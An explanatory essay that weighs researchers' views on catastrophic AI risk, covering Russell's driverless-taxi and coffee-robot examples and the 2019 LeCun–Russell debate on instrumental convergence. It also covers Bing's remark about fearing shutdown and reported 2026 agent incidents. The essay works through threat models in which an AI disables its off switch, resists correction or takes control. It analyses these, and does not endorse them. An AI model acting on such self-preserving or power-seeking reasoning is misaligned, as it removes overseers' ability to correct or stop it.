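A passenger tells a driverless taxi to get her to the airport, 30 kilometres away, and its software picks whichever plan takes the fewest minutes. The trip takes 30 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour and 10 minutes at 180. The danger to pedestrians isn't part of the calculation, so the software would pick a faster plan however dangerous it was, even to save one second. A human driver with the same instruction slows down at crossings because he knows what else his passengers care about.

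She could add a penalty for hitting pedestrians, but then the fastest plan might run through a field of lettuces. She could penalize that as well, but she would have to think of everything in advance. She couldn't rely on a stop button to make up for what she forgot, because staying switched on is an instrumental subgoal for a clever enough taxi too.

Russell wants to replace the fixed objective with a single purpose, "the realization of human preferences", as 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* records it, and to leave the machine uncertain what those preferences are. Say the taxi now finds a short cut through a street market. Its software gives a 60% chance that the passenger would welcome this, which would be worth 10 points to her, and a 40% chance that it would horrify her, which would cost her 30. It compares three plans:

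- Taking the short cut without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.
- Going the long way round is worth 0.
- Proposing the short cut and letting her veto it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The taxi does best by leaving the decision, and the stop button, with her. More generally, if $p$ is the chance that she would welcome a plan, $a$ what she gains if she does and $b$ what she loses if she doesn't, her veto adds

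$$\min\bigl(pa,\ (1-p)b\bigr)$$

to the best the taxi could do without it. Russell and colleagues at Berkeley have proved a more general version of this result.

The formula also shows that the veto gives less protection as the machine approaches certainty, whether or not the machine is right. The veto adds only 0.3 points at $p = 0.99$ and nothing at $p = 1$. The calculation also assumes that the passenger knows what she wants and can answer before the taxi reaches the market.

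Russell warns of a "gorilla problem", in which people could end up depending on machines for their future as gorillas now depend on people. Fortson also asked why a machine with that much power over us would go on serving us. Russell replied that we shouldn't assume machines will treat us as we have treated other species. The two views are compatible because engineers will have some influence, for better or worse, over what machines aim at, which gorillas never had over what people want.

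A more awkward problem for Russell's argument is that the chatbots of 2023 don't fit the standard model neatly. They learned largely by imitating text, and nobody gave them an explicit objective about the world. The argument therefore applies better to the taxi than to ChatGPT. Extending it to language models requires an explanation of how training could give them aims of their own, which Bengio has since tried to supply.

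### One origin or several?

Russell doesn't claim to have discovered the problem. Near the start of *The Future of AI*, a lecture for Berkeley undergraduates, he quoted Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Turing gave no reason why the machines' aims would differ from ours. He didn't claim the idea as his own either, and referred his audience to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

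The part about aims came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. In an article in *Science* in 1960, he discussed a program that had learned to play draughts better than the man who wrote it, Arthur Samuel. Wiener thought that a machine might act too fast for people to interfere, so they had better be sure they had given it "the purpose which we really desire". He compared the danger to old tales in which someone gets a wish granted to the letter. (Samuel wrote a rebuttal for the same journal, saying that a machine has no will and only carries out people's instructions. But Wiener was worried about precisely those instructions.)

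In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Bostrom built on these arguments in *Superintelligence*.

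Good and Turing talked about thinking machines while they worked together on breaking German codes during the war, and Wiener discussed his ideas with Turing in England in 1947. But these men supplied different parts of the argument. Butler, Turing and Good thought that a superior intelligence would end up in charge, while Wiener thought that a machine would pursue what people had asked for instead of what they meant. Omohundro's point connects the two ideas, since it gives a machine with the wrong aim a reason to take charge. By the time Russell set the argument out in 2019, it had at least two sources, which people had been combining for decades.

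The early writers had little evidence. Wiener had a draughts program, and the others had even less. Several clever people thought of the danger before anyone could build the machine, which shows that the idea comes naturally. But natural ideas can be wrong, and the people who have them may all make the same mistake. The later writers, for instance, all imagine a machine that pursues a goal single-mindedly. If capable machines turn out not to work like that, these writers are all wrong for the same reason, and their number adds no support.

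Russell's own contribution was to identify the fault in the methods he had taught for most of his career. He knew those methods as well as anyone and had little to gain professionally by calling them wrong, so his agreement carries more weight than that of someone who had merely found the older argument persuasive.

Russell's standing also gave the argument credibility that its logic alone had not. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called *Human Compatible* important as an "artifact", a proof that top scientists now thought the subject worth a book. Bostrom's book had served that purpose before, but Bostrom was a philosopher. The two books share much of their argument, so Bostrom and Russell are not fully independent authorities. Bengio's praise appears at the front of the Penguin edition of *Human Compatible* ("Essential reading if you care about our future"), so readers in 2020 could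 already have taken his name as one more endorsement, though he was still working much as before.

### Hofstadter and the fear of being eclipsed

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which is partly about how a self could arise in a brain made of lifeless molecules. His answer involves loops in which a system comes to represent itself. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from June 2023, he told Amy Jo Kim that he had expected AI to take hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind, and had never imagined that AI would surpass it.

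Hofstadter listed what had weakened that belief: a computer's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, then programs that beat the best Go players, better machine translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and even poetry. Language models also contradicted his theory. He described them as *feed-forward* networks, in which signals pass through the layers in only one direction, and he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from one. This made him suspect that the human mind was less complex than he had supposed when he wrote his books.

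People discussing the interview under the forum post *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & A.I. Risk* (2023) objected to his description of language models, though the failure of a prediction from a theory he had held for decades sounds like strong evidence. A language model adds each word it writes to the text and then runs through the whole text again to choose the next one, so there is a loop, even if it goes through the model's written output. Another commenter thought this loop was very limited compared with what happens in a brain. Either way, Hofstadter's theory may have survived better than he feared, but that doesn't make his forecast of hundreds of years look any better.

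He also explained why he could no longer call the chatbots' output meaningless. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced grammatical sentences by choosing words at random. Those words meant nothing, he thought, because they didn't keep track of anything in the world. ChatGPT's words mostly do, so he felt obliged to grant it meaning, and then ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far down it we were. He hadn't overlooked the blunders, either. ChatGPT had recently offered a proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd. (Try *n* = 1.)

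Hofstadter was terrified that humanity would be "eclipsed". He thought machines would soon understand so much more than people that they would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. Part of him expected this to take five years, part of him expected twenty, and part of him had no idea. He said it might be all right if it took hundreds of years. He found it "certainly conceivable", but not clear, that the machines would destroy humanity.

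Hofstadter's concern did not rest on the control argument, since he said nothing about badly specified objectives or machines that resist correction. He would have just as much to grieve over if Russell's taxi worked perfectly and stopped whenever its passenger asked, because it would still be cleverer than she was. Yet *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described his beliefs as similar to those of many people who focus on existential risk from AI. Their views are similar on speed and capability, but counting him as a witness for the control claim would credit him with an argument he didn't make.

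Hofstadter's 2023 warning was not a sudden change of mind, because he had already been afraid of AI for years. In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of his, described a 2014 meeting between him and about 20 engineers at Google. Several of them said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them into the field. Hofstadter told them that he was "terrified". Chess programs and a program that composed passable imitations of Chopin had upset him. He was afraid that the things he most valued in the human mind would turn out to be easy to mechanise.

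In the years after that meeting, Hofstadter energetically criticised language models in public. His fear was at least nine years old by 2023, but his estimate of the machines had changed. He hated the conclusion and spent years pointing out reasons to doubt it, which makes it less likely that his earlier fear led him to accept it too easily. He told Kim he had seen an interview in which Hinton partly regretted his life's work. Hinton may have encouraged him to speak, but the fear was too old to have come from that interview.

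### Grosse, Duvenaud and the Toronto department

Grosse told Lambert that for most of his 17 years in the field "things seemed to be moving very slowly", so that it hardly made sense to talk about human-level AI. Then models began to improve in "extremely regular ways" as companies added data and computing power. He came to think the models' remaining faults were a matter of degree. He told University of Toronto Magazine that in 2019 he would have said deep learning could do many amazing things but couldn't reason.

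He told the magazine that the rest of his view came from discussions of AI risk, which he had followed "for a long time". He had more or less accepted that very powerful AI would probably end badly, but he thought it was far away. Bengio's history is much the same, in that both men already knew the argument before faster progress made it urgent.

Grosse's change was well under way before ChatGPT, though. On the Future of Life Institute's undated page *Roger Grosse*, he wrote that people would probably build machines smarter than themselves within a few decades and that their only hope was to prepare well in advance. The web address of his photograph on that page contains the date September 2021, so he probably wrote the statement around then. His planned projects included a study of when "mesa-optimizers" arise, meaning trained networks that have come to pursue goals of their own. AI safety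 researchers had coined the word only in 2019, so he had been reading their work fairly closely.

He has since worked on a way to check one step of the argument. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it was afraid of being shut down. Grosse doesn't think it felt fear, but he wants to know what produced the words. His group uses *influence functions*, which estimate how much each piece of training text contributed to an output. If the words trace back to science-fiction stories about conscious machines, the chatbot was probably imitating them. He would be much more concerned if some part of the training had rewarded self-preserving behaviour. Turing and Good lacked this kind of evidence, which could either strengthen or weaken the case for worry.

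David Duvenaud, another professor in Grosse's department, had also taken up AI safety before ChatGPT. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), conducted on 2 February 2022, almost ten months before ChatGPT's release, he called himself "a hanger-on to the AI safety world" and estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on safety research. He thought expensive systems comparable to skilled office workers might appear in five or ten years and transform everything five or ten years later, though it could well take a decade or two longer.

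The people Duvenaud mentioned were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, all of whom had written about AI risk for years, and the economist Robin Hanson. The published transcript leaves out his answer about how he first heard of AI safety, but he did say that he stayed because the people impressed him, above all by how honest they were with themselves. He said that others had thought about the future much longer than he had, and that he seemed to be "coming to similar conclusions as them". That agreement can't have reassured him much if he had got the conclusions from their writing. He was alert to the problem in general, remarking that the worth of AI safety can be shown only by argument and that people "should generally not trust themselves to evaluate arguments".

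Part of his worry does look like his own. He wondered why people in AI safety didn't talk more about runaway governments, and he feared AI would make a permanent dictatorship easier to maintain. He also expected people to lose power once the economy no longer needed them, even if no AI rebelled. He later developed this idea with others in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Forethought's *Politics and power post automation* mentions when introducing him.

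When Gates asked whether colleagues at his institution had heard of AI safety, Duvenaud answered, "Oh, certainly." The argument was therefore circulating at Hinton's university a year before he emailed Grosse. Hinton could have heard it there, though nobody has shown that he did. Their colleague Sheila McIlraith later repeated it in the magazine article about Grosse, where she explained unwanted subgoals with a robot that goes to fetch coffee and may hurt people in the queue. She credited the example to Russell. She was also among the 24 experts, including Hinton and Bengio, who signed a paper on managing AI risks in October 2023. That week, Hinton advised students to work on AI safety and named Grosse and Duvenaud as people who already did (Sorensen, 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event*).

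Both have also worked for Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as focused on safety. Grosse joined its alignment team during a sabbatical, as the University of Toronto's *What Now?* reports, and Duvenaud led a team there that tested models for misaligned behaviour. The *David Duvenaud* page on the website of LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, now lists him among the people connected with it. Both men held their views before they took these jobs, so the jobs don't explain the views. But they now speak from within the same small circle of people and institutions as Bengio.

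### Findings on the four claims

| | Timing | Capability | Control | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Weak support. In 2019 he allowed 70 or 80 years and expected to be wrong. | Partly his own reasoning: a machine that can read will soon know more than any person. Good's argument came earlier. | The best witness of the four. He inherited the argument and added an expert's diagnosis of his own field's methods. | Takeover follows from the control claim. His fear of cheap swarms of killer drones is separate and concerns misuse. |
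| Hofstadter | Independent surprise, but at much the same systems that surprised Hinton and Bengio, and with very vague dates. | Mostly his own, from the failure of his expectations about minds. | No testimony. | He finds extinction conceivable. His main fear is that machines will make people insignificant. |
| Grosse | His own, from watching models improve and begin to reason. | He doubts that brains do anything a chip can't, which supports parity more than superiority. | Accepted from the AI safety literature. He now has tools that could test part of it. | Mostly borrowed along with the control claim. |
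| Duvenaud | A fairly short estimate from before ChatGPT, so the chatbot can't have caused it. | Much the same view as the AI safety writers he had read. | Largely from the same writers, though he adds that people may never agree on what a machine should aim at. | Partly his own, through political and economic loss of power. |

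## Yann LeCun

LeCun met the argument for catastrophic risk about as early as Hinton and Bengio did. All three signed a 2015 open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial" (Korbonits, 2015, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*). The letter came with a research document, apparently the one that David Krueger quoted to Bengio's group to explain why a machine might resist a shutdown. Signing the letter doesn't show that LeCun read the document, but by 2019 he was publicly arguing about whether machines would resist shutdown, so ignorance of the argument can't explain his calm in 2023.

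LeCun saw the same chatbots as the others. In April 2023 he called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily", and in June he wrote that AI would save the world, Lambert reported. He grants most of the capability claim, so his disagreement is with the other three claims.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large companies make them, because they learn from text, and text holds only a thin, abstract part of what people know. He supports this with a calculation, which appears in CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), at about 3 bytes each. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, or 100 in round numbers, and a person would need a few hundred thousand years to read it. A child of four has been awake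 for about 16,000 hours, while the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{TB}.$$

So the child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the model has from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun wants to build *world models*, systems that learn to predict what will happen around them and how their own actions would affect it, so that they can plan.

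Bytes are a crude measure of how much there is to learn, though. A child looking at a blank wall still receives 2 megabytes a second, while text records what people thought worth writing down after a lot of experience. Children born blind also grow up to reason as well as anyone else. The calculation makes it plausible that text leaves a lot out, but it can't show that a machine needs the missing part to plan or do harm.

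LeCun held that a system has to act on the world to understand it. Hinton told Lambert that this was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. Hinton also expected later models to learn from pictures and from controlling robots, which LeCun has called easier said than done. If Hinton is right, LeCun has found a limit on learning from text, and companies may be able to get past it with the kind of networks they already have.

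On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed it with the company's model Claude, and specialists certified a computer-checked version the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said there was still no fully self-driving car, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robot came close to an eight-year-old. Somebody objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, which is more or less LeCun's own argument.

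In Seoul that October, he had already made an exception for mathematics and software when he said that present AI mostly replays what people already know (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*), so the proof doesn't refute him. He may be right that machines will stay worse than people at many physical tasks for a long time, and on a strict reading of "as capable as people" that would count against the timing claim. It counts much less against the catastrophe claim, because a system that can't do those tasks might still be able to break into a power grid.

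Before a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun told Griffiths (2023) that the systems behind ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and would still be so if people could scale them up to human level, which he doubted. He bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. Three and a half years later, companies were still building on them. His reassurance about control therefore depends partly on his forecast that language models will be replaced, and if that forecast fails, his own opinion of these models supports the control claim. In Seoul he sounded milder and said that developers can adjust the models so that they don't give dangerous answers, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that people can keep a capable agent under control.

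### Orangutans and elephants

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and doesn't supply the goal. People want to survive and dominate, they wrote, because evolution built those drives into a social primate. AI never went through natural selection, so it has no such drives unless somebody puts them in. They noted that orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and that the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Even among people, they added, those who seek power are rarely the smartest.

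This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine would want to rule merely because it was intelligent. But the argument about instrumental subgoals doesn't depend on the machine wanting to rule, only on control being useful for its assigned task, such as delivering parcels.

The orangutan example still counts somewhat against that version. Orangutans have goals, such as food, that more territory would help them achieve, yet they don't try to take over the forest. Soon after the article appeared, LeCun himself concluded from this that instrumental subgoals must be much weaker drives than built-in ones. But orangutans can't work out what they would gain from a well-organised campaign, whereas people can, and some have run such campaigns.

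The article is less reassuring about misuse. It concedes that humans might one day command armies of superintelligent robots in a third world war. LeCun told Griffiths in 2023 that dangerous people had always had access to technology, and that good people would have more powerful AI because they were more numerous and better funded. That argument may hold for spam or propaganda, where defenders can repair the damage afterwards, but it is less reassuring about weapons that one attacker can use and a whole population must defend against.

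### The argument on Facebook

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and a long debate followed in the comments in October 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. One commenter, Elliot Olds, told LeCun that he had never addressed the main worry, that power and survival help with almost any goal.

Stuart Russell then made the point mathematically. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a person has some chance, however small, of switching it off first. The robot also has a button that disables the person. Its best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody has programmed it with hatred or a fear of death.

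Let the coffee be worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown be $\varepsilon$. Leaving the person alone is worth $1-\varepsilon$ to the robot, and pressing the button is worth 1, so it presses even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The main replies amount to putting a price on the button. Suppose that pressing it brings a chance $r$ that other people retaliate and stop the robot, and that the designers have built in a penalty $c$ for harming anyone. Then pressing is worth $1-r-c$, and the robot does it only if

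$$r + c < \varepsilon.$$

Zador's case was about $r$. A robot that wasn't all-powerful would run a considerable risk by attacking people, who might have robots of their own to protect them. An all-powerful one could put a force field round its off switch and hurt nobody. (Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.)

LeCun's was mostly about $c$. One would have to be "unbelievably stupid", he wrote, to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and he compared the worry to a fear of cars without brakes. He had other defences in reserve:

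- The robot has no more reason to survive once the coffee has arrived.
- People can add new terms to its objective when it misbehaves, much as they use education and laws on each other.
- Its body is vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine built only to stop it would win if the two had similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists.

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to save the person, so LeCun was right that a simple term in the objective fixes Russell's example. But the example contains only one kind of harm. In a city, the penalty would cover only the harms somebody had thought of, and Richard Mallah, another commenter, said there were too many to write down. The risk of retaliation also shrinks as the machine becomes more powerful.

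LeCun offered his employer, Facebook, as evidence that people correct bad objectives. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell answered that this supported his own argument, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable. They could both be right about Facebook and still disagree about whether there would be time to correct a mistake in a far more powerful machine. A machine that judges changes by its present objective also has a reason to prevent the correction. LeCun answered that engineers, unlike parents or lawmakers, can alter the objective directly.

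Bengio summarised each side for the other. He thought it was unclear whether people could solve the problem of misaligned aims, but reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. He also worried that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one. When LeCun proposed using AI systems to set the objectives of other AI systems, Bengio objected that systems trained for that role tend to be biased. He liked Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain about what people want.

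So Bengio had made much of his 2023 case by 2019, and LeCun had already replied to a good deal of it. They also agreed that the machines they were debating were a long way off. Bengio said they would not arrive soon, and LeCun said that until somebody had the beginnings of a design they were "arguing about the sex of angels". After ChatGPT, Bengio no longer found that reassuring, but LeCun still did. He told Griffiths that for researchers the real surprises had come two or three years earlier. Both men already knew the argument well, so exposure to it can't explain why only Bengio changed his mind. The difference lay in what each of them took the chatbots to be.

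According to TurnTrout's later *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, nobody significantly changed their mind during the debate. TurnTrout thought the participants should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is a machine's best plan, given the real world and the objectives it might have. In the notation above, this is how often $r+c$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Russell had shown that it can be. Zador thought it almost never would be when the plan was to kill everyone, and neither had a way to measure how often it happens.

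### Jet engines and sandboxes

LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He compared human-level AI to the turbojet in 1930, when nobody could have explained how to make one safe because nobody had built one. He expected human-level AI to arrive in steps. The first versions would be much less intelligent than people and would run in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment where their makers could switch them off. If nobody could make such machines safe, he thought people would stop building them, as they had stopped work on nuclear-powered cars and rockets after the 1950s.

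He has a point about the order of events, since engineers learn most of what they know about safety by building things, and it is hard to design brakes for a vehicle nobody can describe. But this method works because a failed engine destroys one aircraft and leaves the engineers alive to study the wreckage. His nuclear example also leaves out that people kept nuclear weapons even though they gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

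LeCun also had a design of his own in mind. In 2019 he had said that autonomous systems would need an objective with a trainable part, so that their handlers could teach them to behave. In 2023 he told Griffiths that he had found a potential solution to the safety problem but hadn't built it, "So we don't know if it works". A moment later he said that he had a solution and so wasn't worried. Bengio also came to put his hopes in an unfinished design of his own, but he kept warning people.

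In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed.

LeCun may well be right about the cause, but his explanation is an awkward defence of what he said in 2023, when he was counting on competent builders and secure sandboxes. A machine that breaks into somebody else's computers because it is doing exactly what people asked is also rather like Russell's taxi. But LeCun had said in 2019 that there would be mistakes, as there were when early jetliners lost their wings, and his view predicts failures that people survive and can study. It would count against him if laboratories kept having such failures with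 stronger systems after having a chance to fix the cause. Forlini was already writing of a "recent string" of incidents.

### The dispute with Hinton

LeCun had complained in May 2023 that Hinton was new to the subject. He told Griffiths that Hinton's change of mind was an "epiphany", saying that Hinton had thought human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away, now thought it might be 20, and so had suddenly started to consider the consequences. LeCun is about right on the dates, but Hinton was already considering the consequences in 2015, when he doubted that people could control a smarter machine. Being new to the subject would not show that Hinton's reasoning is bad. At most, it would mean he had had less time to hear the objections.

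Hinton attributed his disagreement with LeCun to their different views on whether ChatGPT understands what it says. That describes their dispute over timing fairly well, but not the rest of LeCun's case. LeCun's points about dominance, objectives and gradual engineering could all hold even if chatbots understood what they say.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, is a useful check on this because he shared Hinton's view of understanding but not his view of extinction. In June 2023 he published a recorded conversation in which he and Hinton agreed that AI models understand the world and that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had done on warming. That autumn Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. Hinton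 answered him publicly, as VentureBeat reported.

LeCun stopped short of Ng's accusation. He thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried, and wrong, and that they had "an unwarranted superiority complex".

The consensus Hinton and Ng wanted might have helped governments, but it would have been harder to use as evidence. Agreement among climate scientists is informative because it rests on many separate measurements. If a few AI researchers talked until they agreed, the public would hear the same adjusted estimate from each of them. The discussion might expose mistakes, which would be valuable, but outsiders could no longer see that LeCun, one of the best-qualified judges, had started from the same material and not been persuaded.

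### Meta, AMI Labs and the value of a dissenter

In 2023 LeCun's opinion suited his employer, Meta. The company released its models openly, so rules inspired by a fear of extinction could have hurt it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that June, "We're not close to super-intelligence". LeCun has since left Meta after twelve years, seven of them as chief AI scientist. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end and went to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. The firm is based in Paris and aims its models at industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

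LeCun's views didn't soften when he left Meta, which makes it less likely that Meta's interests explained them. But he now has a company whose prospects depend on language models reaching a limit. De Agostini (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that he worries more about *regulatory capture*, in which dominant firms shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out, than about extinction. His company is one of those smaller competitors, so this concern also matches his commercial interests.

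LeCun himself raises the question of shared sources. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded", and noted that Amodei's sister is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for safety research at Bengio's institute in 2017. His underlying claim is that the alarm comes from one social circle. This applies in part to Bengio and Grosse, who took much of the control argument from people in or near that circle, but it can't account for Hinton's work on analog hardware or what Wiener wrote in 1960.

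The dissenters may also share sources. Before LeCun and Zador's article appeared, the psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same case, that intelligence is not the same as a will to power, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. LeCun may have reached this view independently, since he had told the BBC before the 2019 debate that nobody would build robots with human drives. But someone who has already counted Pinker's argument shouldn't count it again at full weight because LeCun makes it too.

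Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term, and he blamed the alarm largely on young people at AI companies who had never built products for real customers. That isn't a reply to the argument about subgoals, but his scepticism doesn't depend on LeCun's theory of how machines should learn.

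Support from two of the three laureates is weaker evidence for the warnings than support from all three would have been, but LeCun's dissent affects some claims more than others. He accepts the capability claim, so his dissent doesn't weaken it. On timing, at least going by his 2023 figures, he disagrees with Hinton and Bengio more about the method than about the dates. His dissent is evidence against the control claim and the half of the catastrophe claim that concerns a takeover, and nobody could have predicted his position from Hinton's or Bengio's.

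LeCun's dissent makes it a little less likely that Hinton and Bengio, who did change their minds, agree only because of the background they share with him. He trained in the same laboratories and had the same chatbots available that winter, and this was not enough to alarm him.

Each side has a psychological explanation for the other. LeCun sees "paranoia" in the AI laboratories, and Bengio said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that some people are "in denial" about AI's progress. Bengio's 2019 guess about the 99.9% is probably more useful than these explanations. Bengio would speak out over a 1% chance of extinction, while LeCun, in April 2023, thought a takeover very improbable and saw no cause for alarm. Two people could have similar probabilities in mind and still behave this differently. In October 2026, though, LeCun told Forlini that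 he wasn't worried "at all", and he gave no probability.

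## Open letters and surveys of researchers

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and LeCun have each explained their views at length. Thousands of their colleagues have only signed an open letter or answered a survey. If each had judged the danger independently, the opinions of a few famous people would hardly affect the totals.

### What a signature shows

A signature on the March 2023 pause letter mainly shows that someone favoured a pause. Hinton didn't sign, though by Roger Grosse's account he was already deeply pessimistic in private. People could sign without fearing a catastrophe, because the letter cited propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control.

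The statement of 30 May avoided policy disputes by proposing no policies. David Krueger says he initiated it. The Center for AI Safety released it with the signatures of more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The forum announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, listed Hinton and Bengio first, followed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One commenter liked the focus on public figures and thought such a simple text would attract a broad coalition.

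A broad coalition helps persuade governments, but it makes the signatures harder to interpret. Suppose the organisers of a statement like this write to 200 researchers. Half have studied the arguments and are worried. The other half have never looked into the matter, but they respect Hinton and see nothing objectionable in the sentence. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second sign, the list has 100 names, but 40 of them are evidence only of respect for Hinton. Readers of the list can't tell which 40 these are, or how many people read the sentence and declined to sign.

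Famous names at the top of a statement also make it safer for others to sign, which need not reduce the value of their signatures. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble as saying that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to overcome this. To the extent that it did, it brought out opinions people already held. The forum commenter was pleased to see the philosopher David Chalmers, who hadn't been very vocal about the issue. Chalmers had published a long paper on the intelligence explosion in 2010, so he can't have got the idea from Hinton's interviews. Readers who don't know about the paper can't tell this from his signature.

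Ten consecutive names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page illustrate the mix of signatories. They include two moral philosophers, Peter Railton and Peter Singer, and the president of a foreign-policy institute, none of whom is an authority on how neural networks learn. They also include Sheila McIlraith, Hinton's colleague in Toronto, and Krueger, Bengio's former student. All ten may have thought hard about the question, but their signatures clearly represent far fewer than ten independent technical judgements.

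Later texts added fewer new voices than their number suggests, because some of the same people kept signing. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. In September 2026 they and others co-wrote a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Co-authors normally argue over a text until they can all accept it. The paper may therefore be better reasoned than anything they would have written separately, but it counts as only one report in a tally of independent opinions.

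The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is potentially more interesting because people who work at an AI company may have used systems that nobody outside has seen. Their worry could therefore rest on evidence that Hinton and Bengio don't have. But a signature can't convey that evidence, and colleagues who have all used the same unreleased system are not fully independent witnesses, since they are judging the same evidence.

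SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes conversations that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and that safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, urged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. She is also one of the ten names from the 2023 list, so anyone who adds the interviews to the statement will count her twice.

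### Asking in private

Surveys avoid some of these problems. The organisers choose whom to ask, people who disagree can say so, and respondents don't see Hinton's name next to the question. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks when they expect *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

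*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the survey results for 2022 and 2023, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives further details. AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below for that survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

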